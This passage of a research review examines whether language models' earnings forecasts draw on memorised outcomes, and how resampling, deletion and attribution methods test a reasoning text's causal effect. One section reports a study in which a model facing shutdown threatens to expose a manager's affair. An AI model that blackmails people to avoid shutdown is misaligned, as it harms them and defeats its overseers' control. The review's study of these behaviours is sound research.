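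Adding the model's one-word forecast to the baseline would not fully solve the problem either. If the model writes more emphatically about outcomes it recalls, the ratio analysis would still be credited with accuracy that comes from memory.

Sarkar and Vafa found that remembered events enter a model's written analysis. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. They instructed it to consider only information up to the call, yet 6.8 percent of its answers mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist at the time. Without that instruction, 12.2 percent did.

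Most hindsight would be harder to notice. When Sarkar and Vafa widened the search to "pandemic", "disease outbreak" and "supply chain", they found at least one of these terms in 26.6 percent of the answers, compared with 19.7 percent for a matching set of calls from 2018. A warning about supply chains reads like ordinary analysis, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it came from the call or from later news.

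Memory can affect a model's forecasts as well as its wording. Sarkar and Vafa also gave Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives. Even in races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which political scientists usually treat as unpredictable, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time. However, the biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, and if some mentioned later events, part of this accuracy came from the input rather than from memory.

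### Guessing the company and the year

Those prompts contained names and dates, but Kim and colleagues had removed both from the accounts they used. To check whether GPT-4 could still identify the company and year, they gave it 10,000 randomly chosen sets of accounts and asked for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year. GPT-4 had to answer even if it could only guess.

GPT-4 identified the company in 0.07 percent of cases. This is no better than chance, since ten names drawn at random from the 15,401 companies would include the right one about 0.065 percent of the time. It almost always named the same ten companies, including Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right in 2.95 percent of cases and answered 2020 or 2021 about 96 percent of the time, whatever the true year. Kim and colleagues calculated that answering this way would be correct 3.3 percent of the time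 by chance.

The researchers left the stepwise analysis out of this test to save money. Writing out an analysis might have helped GPT-4 recall something, so they repeated the test on 500 cases with the stepwise prompt. GPT-4's accuracy was again very low.

GPT-4 can identify companies when it has better clues. Sarkar and Vafa gave the same version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) 100 excerpts from earnings calls with the company's name removed, and it named the company in 70 percent of them. When they also removed product names, it named the company in 61 percent. For 1,000 calls without dates, its guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. Its failure with the standardised accounts therefore seems to be due to the lack of clues in them rather than a general inability to identify companies.

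This makes one version of the rival account very unlikely, the version in which GPT-4 could recall an outcome only after recognising the company by name. In that case memory could have affected about 7 forecasts in 10,000, but the invented model above had to recall a fifth of all outcomes to reach 60 percent.

With the simple prompt, which did not require a stepwise analysis, GPT-4 had the same accounts and the same memory but was right only 52 percent of the time. If the accounts had directly triggered recall of the outcomes, it should have done better.

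But a memory can affect a forecast even if the model can't identify where it came from. An unusual set of figures might make "decrease" more likely because similar figures appeared in the training data next to news of a loss, and GPT-4 could still answer "Tesla" when forced to name the company. As the probe experiments showed, a model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its text. A stricter test would be to train a probe to predict the company, industry or decade from the activations, but this would need an open model because outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's activations.

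Guessing games also can't detect general hindsight. Li and colleagues point out that a model may have a "time-traveler's advantage", because it can apply methods and knowledge developed only after the period in question. For example, the 59 accounting variables in Kim and colleagues' comparison come from a 1989 study. GPT-4 may have learned from such research which ratios mattered in the 1970s, and it could use that knowledge without identifying the company or year.

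### Forecasts past the training cutoff

A model can't remember an outcome that nobody had reported when its training data ended. Kim and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 companies' 2022 accounts and asked it to forecast their 2023 earnings, which the companies published in early 2024. GPT-4 was right 58.96 percent of the time, compared with 59.10 percent for the trained neural network. Over the last ten years of the main sample, GPT-4 averaged 58.01 percent.

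The model's cutoff was in some doubt because OpenAI's documentation later gave December 2023 for the newest version. By that month, most companies had published financial results for the first three quarters of 2023. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an older version that had a confirmed cutoff of April 2023 and found similar results.

So GPT-4's accuracy did not collapse once memory was unavailable, as it would have for the model in the invented example. A smaller loss is harder to rule out. If the test covered about 2,800 companies, the yearly average in the main sample, the margin of error on the 58.96 percent accuracy is about 1.8 points, even if the companies' outcomes are independent. Some years are also much harder to predict than others. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 50 to 61 percent between 2012 and 2021, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in a single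 year.

Comparing GPT-4 with the neural network helps because the network faces the same difficult years but has no memory of later news. The conclusion depends on which baseline we use. The network led by 0.14 points in 2023, exactly its lead over the whole sample. But the paper's year-by-year figures don't match that overall result. In those figures, GPT-4 leads by 0.86 points on average, and 2023 is the first year it falls behind, a drop of one point in relative accuracy.

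A one-point drop could still be due to chance. If the two methods disagreed on a fifth of 2,800 companies, the margin of error on a single year's difference would be about 1.7 points.

Kim and colleagues also looked at years in which the economy unexpectedly deteriorated, and found that GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. If GPT-4 had recognised the accounts from before a crisis and remembered the crisis, it should have done unusually well in those years. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

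| Fiscal year | GPT-4 | Neural network | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (oil shock) | 57.32% | 55.93% | 1.39 |
| 2008 (financial crisis) | 51.06% | 50.62% | 0.44 |
| 2009 (financial crisis) | 48.86% | 48.57% | 0.29 |
| 2020 (COVID-19) | 50.25% | 49.72% | 0.53 |

The network's accuracy also fell, as we would expect if neither method had predicted these events. GPT-4's lead was below its average in three of the four years. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not match accounts to years and adjust its forecasts for a known recession. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 did not recall individual companies' results, since it could recall that one company did well in 1995 without using knowledge of the wider economy.

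The results for small companies are more relevant to whether GPT-4 remembered outcomes. Its training data probably contained much more about large companies, so memory should have helped it most with those. Yet its advantage over the network was among small ones. When company size fell by one standard deviation, GPT-4's accuracy dropped by 3.4 points and the network's by 5.5.

Li and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Their press releases came from the four quarters before and the four after the April 2023 cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo made larger errors in the later period, perhaps because it could no longer draw on remembered information. But the forecasts were for a year ahead, so the outcomes for many of the earlier releases also came after the cutoff. The training data may instead have contained less about the state of the economy in late 2023 than in 2022, or the later period may have been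 harder to predict.

Sarkar and Vafa regard comparisons of accuracy before and after the training cutoff as indirect, because accuracy can fall after the cutoff without look-ahead bias, and can stay the same despite such bias if the later period is easier to forecast. The model's stated confidence did not systematically fall after the cutoff, so a reader can't use it to tell whether a forecast is about a period covered by the model's training data.

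### Measuring what a model remembers

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures recall for each company and date. It builds on work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), who asked a language model for specific historical values of economic and financial variables. According to Gao and colleagues, the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly, and neither masking the input nor telling the model to respect a historical date prevented this. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) also cites Lopez-Lira and colleagues for evidence that models recall stock prices and earnings figures.

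Gao and colleagues ask a simpler question. They give Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, is the probability that it gives a direction:

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

The prompt contains no news or accounts, so a high value must come from training. In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. For that day, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. LAP was clearly above zero on average throughout the years covered by the training data and dropped to almost zero in the year after the December 2023 cutoff.

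The next step is to find out whether this memory affects forecasts made from actual text. Gao and colleagues model a forecast as the honest expectation μ(X) plus a contamination term, whose size is the strength of the memory multiplied by γ, the model's tendency to use what it remembers. If γ is above zero, forecasts should track outcomes more closely where LAP is high. They test this with a regression:

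Y = a + b·F + c·LAP + d·(F × LAP) + error.

A positive d is a warning sign that the model may have remembered outcomes. When the model read news headlines to predict the next day's share returns, a forecast one step more favorable was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. A rise of one standard deviation in LAP increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. When the model read earnings calls to predict investment spending two quarters later, the corresponding increase was 12 percent, with a t-statistic of 2.01, just above the usual threshold for significance. In both cases, d was no longer significant after the cutoff.

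A positive d could also arise because dramatic events are more memorable and move share prices more. Even a reader with no memory of what followed would expect a large return from a headline like Kodak's. The effect disappears after the cutoff, which supports Gao and colleagues' interpretation, but perhaps less than it seems to. LAP was close to zero for nearly all later dates, so the regression had little variation to use.

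Their query would work well with the anonymised earnings forecasts. A researcher could ask GPT-4 whether a named company's earnings rose in a given year, record the LAP, and keep the company's name out of the forecasting prompt. If the anonymised forecasts were no more accurate where LAP was high, the anonymisation probably worked. If they were more accurate, the researcher would have to check whether the trained network was also more accurate on those companies, since well-known companies may just be easier to forecast.

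*Caution Ahead* reports significant look-ahead bias in commercial models and suggests it may account for a considerable share of their apparent predictive power. Gao and colleagues, however, emphasise that the amount of bias depends on the model, prompt, input and outcome. Evidence from headlines and earnings calls therefore doesn't establish how much bias remains in forecasts from anonymised accounts.

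### Models with dated training data

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a fixed date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. They report that larger scale narrows the performance gap between dated and ordinary models.

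The models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) go back further. For each year from 2000 onwards, the researchers continued training the previous year's model on the new year's text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks later versions by asking who won US presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cutoff correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five later elections wrong, as it should. This test would catch a serious leak, but not a few misdated articles about a small company's profits. The paper acknowledges that wrong publication dates can introduce errors.

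Checking the dates of the training texts is not enough, because the selection of texts can contain hindsight even if every text is old. Sarkar and Vafa note that if someone chose the texts later and kept only articles about companies that survived, the model would learn too favourable a picture of small companies.

The text network in the earnings study has a smaller problem of this kind. Its embeddings came from BERT, which was trained on text written after most of the sample years, but BERT never received a company's name and probably recalled little. *NoLBERT* (2025), a related model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, could replace BERT for forecasts from the late 1990s.

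Dated models are much less capable than GPT-4. Even GPT-3.5 was right only 52 percent of the time with the stepwise prompt, so a model with 1.3 billion parameters might fail at the task whether or not it remembered anything. Comparing dated models with each other would be more informative. A researcher could give the 2013 and 2024 versions the same accounts from 2015 and compare their accuracy, then do the same with accounts whose outcomes came after 2024. If the newer model's advantage were larger for 2015, memory would be a likely reason, because general ability should help it in both periods.

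Live tests avoid recall without specially training the model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates models' estimates of economic indicators in real time, before the official figures come out. In earnings research, however, live tests yield only one annual result per company each year.

### Repeating the text test on both sides of the cutoff

Kim and colleagues checked GPT-4's forecasts after the cutoff, but they report no such check for the parts of its text. In principle, the forecasts could stay accurate while the source of the signal in the text changed. The leave-one-part-out test should therefore be repeated for outcomes before and after the cutoff. Llama 3.3 would be suitable because its weights are public and its cutoff is December 2023, so annual results for 2024 and 2025 are now available. A researcher would proceed as follows:

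1. Collect accounts from the same number of companies for outcomes before and after the cutoff, remove names and dates, and have the model analyse them with the stepwise prompt.
2. In each period, train the text network on some companies and test it on others. Record the loss of accuracy when the trend analysis, the ratio analysis or the rationale is missing. Call the loss for the ratio analysis A.
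3. Train a second network on numbers alone, including ratios computed directly from the accounts. Record its loss of accuracy when those ratios are missing, and call it B.
4. Calculate (A before − A after) − (B before − B after).

B measures how useful ratios were in each period to a predictor without memory. Suppose A falls from 3.3 to 1.8 points and B falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Ratios became less useful in general by 0.5 points, so the remaining 1.0 point of A's fall may reflect lost memory.

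A difference that small would be very hard to detect. If leaving out a part changes the prediction for 15 percent of companies, and the four losses are independent, the test needs about 47,000 results in each period for an 80 percent chance of finding a one-point effect. At 2,800 companies a year, collecting that many results would take about 17 years. A three-point effect, which is nearly all of the published loss for the ratio analysis, would need about 5,200 results in each period, or about two years of data. Log loss would probably be more sensitive than accuracy.

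A fall in A after the cutoff might also mean that the model's general knowledge was out of date. Splitting the earlier companies by LAP would help separate this explanation from recall. Outdated knowledge should affect well-remembered and forgotten companies alike, whereas recall should make the ratio analysis look most useful for companies whose results the model can state from their names alone. This comparison needs no results from after the cutoff, so it could use many more years of data.

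## Changing the reasoning and watching the forecast

The tests so far leave the model's text unchanged. To measure a passage's causal influence, a researcher has to change the passage and see whether the forecast F changes. The researcher doesn't need to wait for companies to report their earnings.

The studies described here used exam questions, maths problems, job applications and a simulated office, not forecasts of earnings or anything else. Their methods apply to earnings forecasts more easily than their numerical results do.

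### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

The simplest change is deletion. The researcher takes out the ratio analysis, leaves everything else in place and asks for the forecast again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried more elaborate changes on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight collections of multiple-choice questions, had the model write 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, and altered the text in four ways:

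- *Truncation.* Keep only the first few sentences and ask for the answer at once. Repeat this for every length, from no reasoning at all to the full text, and count how often the answer matches the original one.
- *Inserted errors.* Have another language model rewrite one sentence so that it contains a mistake, throw away everything after it, and let the model continue from there to a new answer.
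- *Paraphrasing.* Reword the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answers become less accurate, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- *Filler.* Replace all the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy holds up, the benefit came from the extra computation that a longer text allows and not from what the text said.

For the invented company, an inserted error might turn "the operating margin rose from 8 to 12 percent" into "fell from 12 to 8 percent".

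The table shows five of the eight collections. The last two columns give averages over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted an error.

| Questions | Change in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by truncation | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | +15.3 points | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | +1.0 | 26% | 31% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | −4.7 | 12% | 23% |
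| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +4.4 | 11% | 20% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | +0.8 | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning for algebra but mostly did not for easy science. How much the reasoning affected answers often did not match how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions, cutting the reasoning changed about a quarter of the answers, although reasoning barely improved accuracy. On text completion, the reasoning influenced answers and made them worse on average. A ratio analysis could likewise strongly influence earnings forecasts without improving them.

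Filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing made little difference, so the content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length or wording. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model typically wrote about four sentences, while current reasoning models write hundreds.

Each of these changes can give a misleading result. If the forecast stays the same after an error is inserted, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have checked the text against the accounts and corrected the mistake. The text would have had a causal influence only in the second case. If the forecast changes, the cause may be chance, because the model generated the rest of the reasoning again and might have reached a different answer even without the error. Having the model also continue from the unaltered sentence,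 as a control, would show how often the forecast changes by chance.

Truncation has another weakness. It reveals what the model would answer if someone interrupted it, which may differ from where the reasoning was heading.

### Letting the model write again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared interruption with resampling, in which the model rewrites the rest of the text from a chosen sentence. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition maths problems and picked ten problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each of these, they took one piece of reasoning that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one. The 20 texts averaged 144 sentences.

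To measure what they call forced-answer importance, they stopped the model after each sentence, added words that introduce a final answer, and recorded what it answered in 100 attempts. They compared the answers before and after the sentence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

summed over all possible answers a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

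Their alternative, counterfactual importance, works as follows for a sentence S:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Go back to the point just before S and let the model write a new sentence T and everything after it, again 100 times.
3. Discard the runs in which T means much the same as S. To judge this, convert both sentences into embeddings and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Keep a run only if the similarity is below 0.8.
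4. Calculate the KL divergence between the answers in the remaining runs and the answers from step 1.

The filter in step 3 matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Comparing S with a near-copy would make S look unimportant even if it had a large influence on the forecast.

Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers forced the model to answer, but when they let it continue, calculations and recalled facts mattered less than sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern.

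One problem, for example, asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. In resampled continuations, its chance of reaching the right answer rises sharply at that sentence. Forcing an answer at the same point shows none of this rise, because the model has made a plan but hasn't calculated anything yet. Once it has the plan, the calculations that follow are nearly certain to appear, so each one changes the expected answer very little.

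A similar result is likely for ratio analyses. Once the model has started to work out the operating margin, resampling the sentence that says 60 / 500 is 12 percent will usually reproduce it. Resampling is more likely to change which ratios the model calculates and whether it judges that a wider margin outweighs a smaller cushion of current assets. But the stepwise prompt in Kim and colleagues' earnings study already sets out much of the plan, so planning sentences may have less influence there than in maths.

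Ten problems are a small basis for general claims, and the researchers chose them because the model's answers varied. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when few runs, for example fewer than ten, pass the filter. If two sentences would each be enough to produce the answer, replacing one may not change the answer.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

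A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, many small components called attention heads give every earlier position a weight and mix in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A researcher with access to the model's internals can set the weights on one sentence to zero, so that no later token receives information from it.

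Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to a sentence in every head and layer, keeping the text fixed. They then compared the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block and averaged the differences within each later sentence. This measures only direct effects. If the rationale repeats the 12 percent margin from the ratio analysis, the model can still read the figure in the rationale after the researcher blocks the ratio analysis.

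They also used resampling to measure links between sentences, checking how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. Blocking and resampling scores agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also captures indirect effects, but blocking may also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

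Looking at the attention weights without changing them is easier but gives weaker evidence. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, typically plans, doubts and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads reduced the model's accuracy on 32 maths problems from 64 to 28 percent, while disabling 512 other heads reduced it to 37 percent. So these heads probably help the model reason. But the attention a sentence received from them had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences.

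### A worked intervention on one company

Suppose a model has read the accounts of the invented company, whose operating margin has widened while its current ratio has fallen. It has written a trend analysis and then a ratio analysis that treats the wider margin as more important. A researcher keeps the text up to this point and lets the model write the rationale and forecast 100 times. The model forecasts an increase in 70 of those runs.

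The researcher then goes back to the end of the trend analysis and lets the model write a new ratio analysis, a new rationale and a new forecast, also 100 times. This time it forecasts an increase 52 times. The original ratio analysis has therefore raised the probability of "increase" by

0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Bogdan and colleagues put the resampled answers first, which gives

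0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.70) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.30) = 0.071 nats.

The reverse order gives 0.067 nats. For a forecast with two possible answers, the difference in percentage points is easier to understand and also shows the direction of the effect.

With 100 runs on each side, chance alone can produce quite a large difference. The standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) = 0.068,

so the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 5 and 31 points. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 700 runs on each side. The filter for similar meanings makes the problem worse. Bogdan and colleagues set their threshold at the median similarity, so about half of the resampled runs drop out on average. With 50 runs left on that side, the margin is between 16 and 17 points, almost as large as the effect.

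Small samples are another problem for KL divergence, because it can't be negative. Even if a passage has no effect, two sets of 100 runs will differ by about 0.01 nats on average, and one comparison in 20 will exceed roughly 0.04 nats. In a text with 144 sentences, about seven sentences that have no effect could exceed 0.04 nats by chance.

The effect of 18 points is relative to the other ratio analyses that the model might have written for the same company, not to having no ratio analysis. If all 100 new versions had also favoured the margin, the difference would have been close to zero, even if the model could not forecast properly without working out the ratios. Deleting the analysis is a better way to test what happens without one, but it leaves a text that the model would rarely produce when the prompt requires ratios.

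A ratio analysis should make the forecast more favourable for some companies and less favourable for others, so the signed effects could average close to zero across many companies even if the analysis strongly influences each forecast. To avoid this, the researcher can average the squared effects and subtract the part due to chance. In this example, that would give 0.18² − 0.068² = 0.028, and the square root is a typical effect of about 17 points.

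### Why handwritten text can mislead

A researcher might prefer to write the replacement by hand, for example "The wider margin comes from one-off savings and will not last." Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that such insertions often have little effect on models.

The researchers used scenarios in which a model works as an office assistant with access to company email. The model learns that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. They compared these with sentences the model produced at the point of insertion, which they found by having it write many continuations and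 picking the ones with the intended meaning.

Inserting sentences from outside hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The text just after the insertion differed less between the two groups. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67 percent of its own sentences and 62 to 65 percent of the outside ones. It continued as though nothing had been inserted after 11 percent of its own sentences and about a quarter of the outside ones.

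Macar and colleagues conclude that a model tends to ignore or correct text it would not have written, so artificial edits can make the reasoning seem less influential than it is. The handwritten sentences may also have been less specific than those written in context, which can refer to the actual decision. One handwritten example, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit almost anywhere.

This finding is consistent with the earlier result from Cox and colleagues, who flipped many answers by replacing the models' entire reasoning with a mistaken argument. A complete argument for the opposite answer is a much larger change than one stray sentence. But the finding means that a researcher who inserts a single sentence and sees no effect can't conclude that the passage didn't matter.

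Choosing among passages that the model wrote itself also avoids the problem that some companies are easier to forecast than others, which affected the studies of forecast errors. If two ratio analyses follow the same accounts and the same trend analysis, any difference between the forecasts after them, apart from chance, comes from the ratio analyses. The comparison still can't show which feature of the ratio analysis was responsible, because an unfavourable one may also be longer, or discuss debt where the favourable one discusses margins.

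Macar and colleagues applied this idea to a decision that resembles an earnings forecast more closely than a maths problem does. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a CV and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The researchers chose eight CVs on which its answers varied, with "yes" in 46 percent of cases on average. They collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each CV and each version of the candidate's name, and resampled only once from every sentence. Then they sorted the sentences about each CV into 32 groups with similar meanings and calculated

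effect of a group = average of [P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)].

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" in 99 percent of cases but had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. For the same reason, a study of earnings forecasts that only correlated sentences with answers would overstate the effect of "earnings will probably increase".

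For earnings forecasts, a researcher could group similar sentences from many analyses, such as "short-term liquidity has weakened". One resampled run per sentence gives a very noisy measurement, but averaging over a large group reduces the noise. For a group of 500 sentences from separate texts, the margin of error for the average effect is about 6 points at most.

### When the model restores what was removed

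A model can undo a deletion. If the researcher removes the ratio analysis but leaves the accounts, the model may work out the margin in the rationale instead. The measured effect then depends on what happens to the rest of the text, as in these invented figures for one company.

| What follows the ratio analysis | "Increase" with the analysis | "Increase" without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original rationale, word for word | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
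| A new rationale each time | 70 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| A new rationale, counting only those without ratios in the second column | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In the first row, deleting the ratio analysis has no visible effect because the original rationale still supports an increase. Any influence the analysis had through that rationale remains in the text. The second row includes that influence, but the model can also restore the missing ratios. The third row is an attempt to remove the content altogether.

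Macar and colleagues developed measures for such cases. One, which they call resilience, is the number of rounds of resampling before a sentence's content disappears. In each round, they resample from the sentence and search the new text for the sentence most similar to it. If the similarity is high enough, they resample again from there. They also use a stricter version of counterfactual importance, which includes only runs in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears anywhere in the new text.

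The stricter measure changed Macar and colleagues' conclusions about the blackmail scenario. Ordinary resampling had made all types of sentence seem about equally important, but now sentences that set out a plan stood out as more important. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after only one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues caution that this isn't definitive evidence about the model's internal motives.

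The stricter measure can also introduce bias, because it selects runs according to what the model wrote later. Suppose the model leaves ratios out of the rationale mainly when another factor, such as falling sales, has already settled its forecast as "decrease". The 50 percent in the last row would then partly reflect those other factors. A researcher can reduce this problem by instructing the model not to mention ratios in any of the runs being compared, but that changes the task.

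### Scoring many passages at once

Testing each passage by resampling takes a lot of computation. For an average text in the maths study, generating 100 new continuations from every sentence would produce about 14,400 in total, or roughly 30 million tokens. Other methods keep the model's answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when parts of the earlier text are removed. These methods take much less computation because the model only has to read text, not generate it.

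Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, did this for documents that a user gives to a model. Their method removes a random selection of sentences from the documents, calculates the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model,

ln [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i. The left side is the logit of p, which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A sentence with a weight of 0.77, for example, could account for a drop from 70 to 52 percent when it is missing.

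Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This keeps the number of tests small. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough for an accurate fit.

Random removal also helps when two passages repeat each other. Some selections leave out both, so the linear model assigns credit to each, much as the Shapley value does.

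Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 removals, it scored at least as well as deleting sentences one at a time or measuring attention. Attention scored nearly as well for one model but badly for the other, which is another reason not to treat attention weights as a measure of influence.

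They distinguish sentences that led the model to make a statement from sentences that support it. A sentence in the accounts may support the forecast "increase" without having influenced it, and the model may base a forecast on a misread figure that doesn't support it. Their method attributes answers to material that the user supplied. In the earnings case, it could score lines of the income statement, which belong to X, but it would need some adaptation to score the model's own reasoning R.

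Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take this step and place their method, AttriCoT, in the same line of work. The researcher divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units, which can be sentences, paragraphs or whole sections. The method then scores how much each unit contributed to every later unit:

1. Delete one unit and leave the rest of the text unchanged.
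2. Run the model over the altered text and calculate the average log probability per token of each later unit.
3. Repeat this for every other unit in turn.
4. For each unit in the output, fit a linear equation that predicts its log probability from the presence or absence of the earlier units.

For the unit t, the equation is

average log probability of t = γ + Σ αₛ [input unit s is present] + Σ βᵣ [earlier output unit r is present] + error,

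where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The coefficients α and β are the scores. Wei and colleagues call this set of equations a structural causal model, because each equation describes how a unit responds when a researcher removes earlier ones.

The standard version deletes only one unit at a time. In that case, the fitted equation reproduces the measurements exactly, and each score is simply the drop in log probability after a deletion. If the model gives the forecast "increase" a probability of 0.90 with the ratio analysis and 0.70 without it, and the forecast is a single token, the score is

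ln 0.90 − ln 0.70 = 0.25.

A second version also deletes random pairs of units. It takes twice as much computation but performed only slightly better in tests. Unlike the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, neither version removes large random selections of text, so passages that repeat each other may still get low scores.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of units. If the units are the balance sheet, income statement, trend analysis, ratio analysis, rationale and forecast, AttriCoT would need six altered texts and one run on the original for each company.

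Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic questions. They deleted the units it ranked highest, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measured how far the log probability of later units fell. A good ranking should produce a large drop. On school maths problems, the drop was 3 to 19 percent larger than with the closest alternative, which is based on the sentence-blocking test by Bogdan and colleagues. On logic puzzles, it was less than 4 percent larger, and for one model the alternative produced a slightly larger drop.

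This comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, because the method and the test both use the drop in log probability after deletion. The alternative uses KL divergence, which is also large when a deletion makes the later text *more* probable. Wei and colleagues also did not compare their scores with scores from resampling, which measures something different.

They also asked each model to rank the units of its own reasoning by importance. These rankings achieved only about 40 to 54 percent of AttriCoT's result on the school maths problems. By this measure, a model's own ranking is a poor substitute for deleting units to see which ones matter.

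In the test texts, a passage's influence on later passages fell quickly with distance. The original question's influence started strong, declined, and usually rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models were returning to the question to check their answers, but they haven't tested this yet. If earnings analyses follow the same pattern, the rationale may draw on the accounts directly as well as on the ratio analysis.

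AttriCoT's scores should not be chained together to infer that an early step affected the forecast. Suppose the ratio analysis has a high score for the rationale, and the rationale has a high score for the forecast. The first score means that the model would have been less likely to write this particular rationale without the ratio analysis. But it might have written a different rationale that led to the same forecast, and only resampling shows which forecasts the alternatives lead to.

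### Designing the test for earnings forecasts

Earnings forecasts have only two possible answers, so a researcher first has to choose whether to record the model's answer or the probability it gives. Recording only the answer hides many changes. If the model answers "increase" whenever it gives an increase a probability above 50 percent, a drop from 90 to 55 percent leaves the answer unchanged, while a drop from 51 to 49 percent reverses it. Asking for a probability, as in the Prophet Arena benchmark, gives a finer measure.

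The probability that the model gives to the word "increase" at the end of its answer is less useful on its own, because the rationale has usually settled the forecast by then, leaving the probability close to 0 or 1. It becomes informative when the researcher averages it over many different rationales.

We also learn little from resampling when the model gives a company the same forecast nearly every time. For this reason, the maths and job application studies selected cases with varied answers. An earnings study could do the same, but it should report how many companies it left out, since its results would apply only to the rest.

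Replacing the ratio analysis without changing the facts is harder. If the researcher writes that the margin fell when the accounts show that it rose, the experiment tests how the model handles a contradiction. Using another company's analysis creates the same problem. The replacement should keep the correct figures and change only the choice of ratios or their interpretation. For the invented company, the researcher could write two versions consistent with the accounts, one in which the wider margin outweighs the fall in the current ratio and one in which the fall matters more.

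A researcher could obtain such versions as follows:

1. Fix the accounts and one trend analysis, and let the model write 50 ratio analyses.
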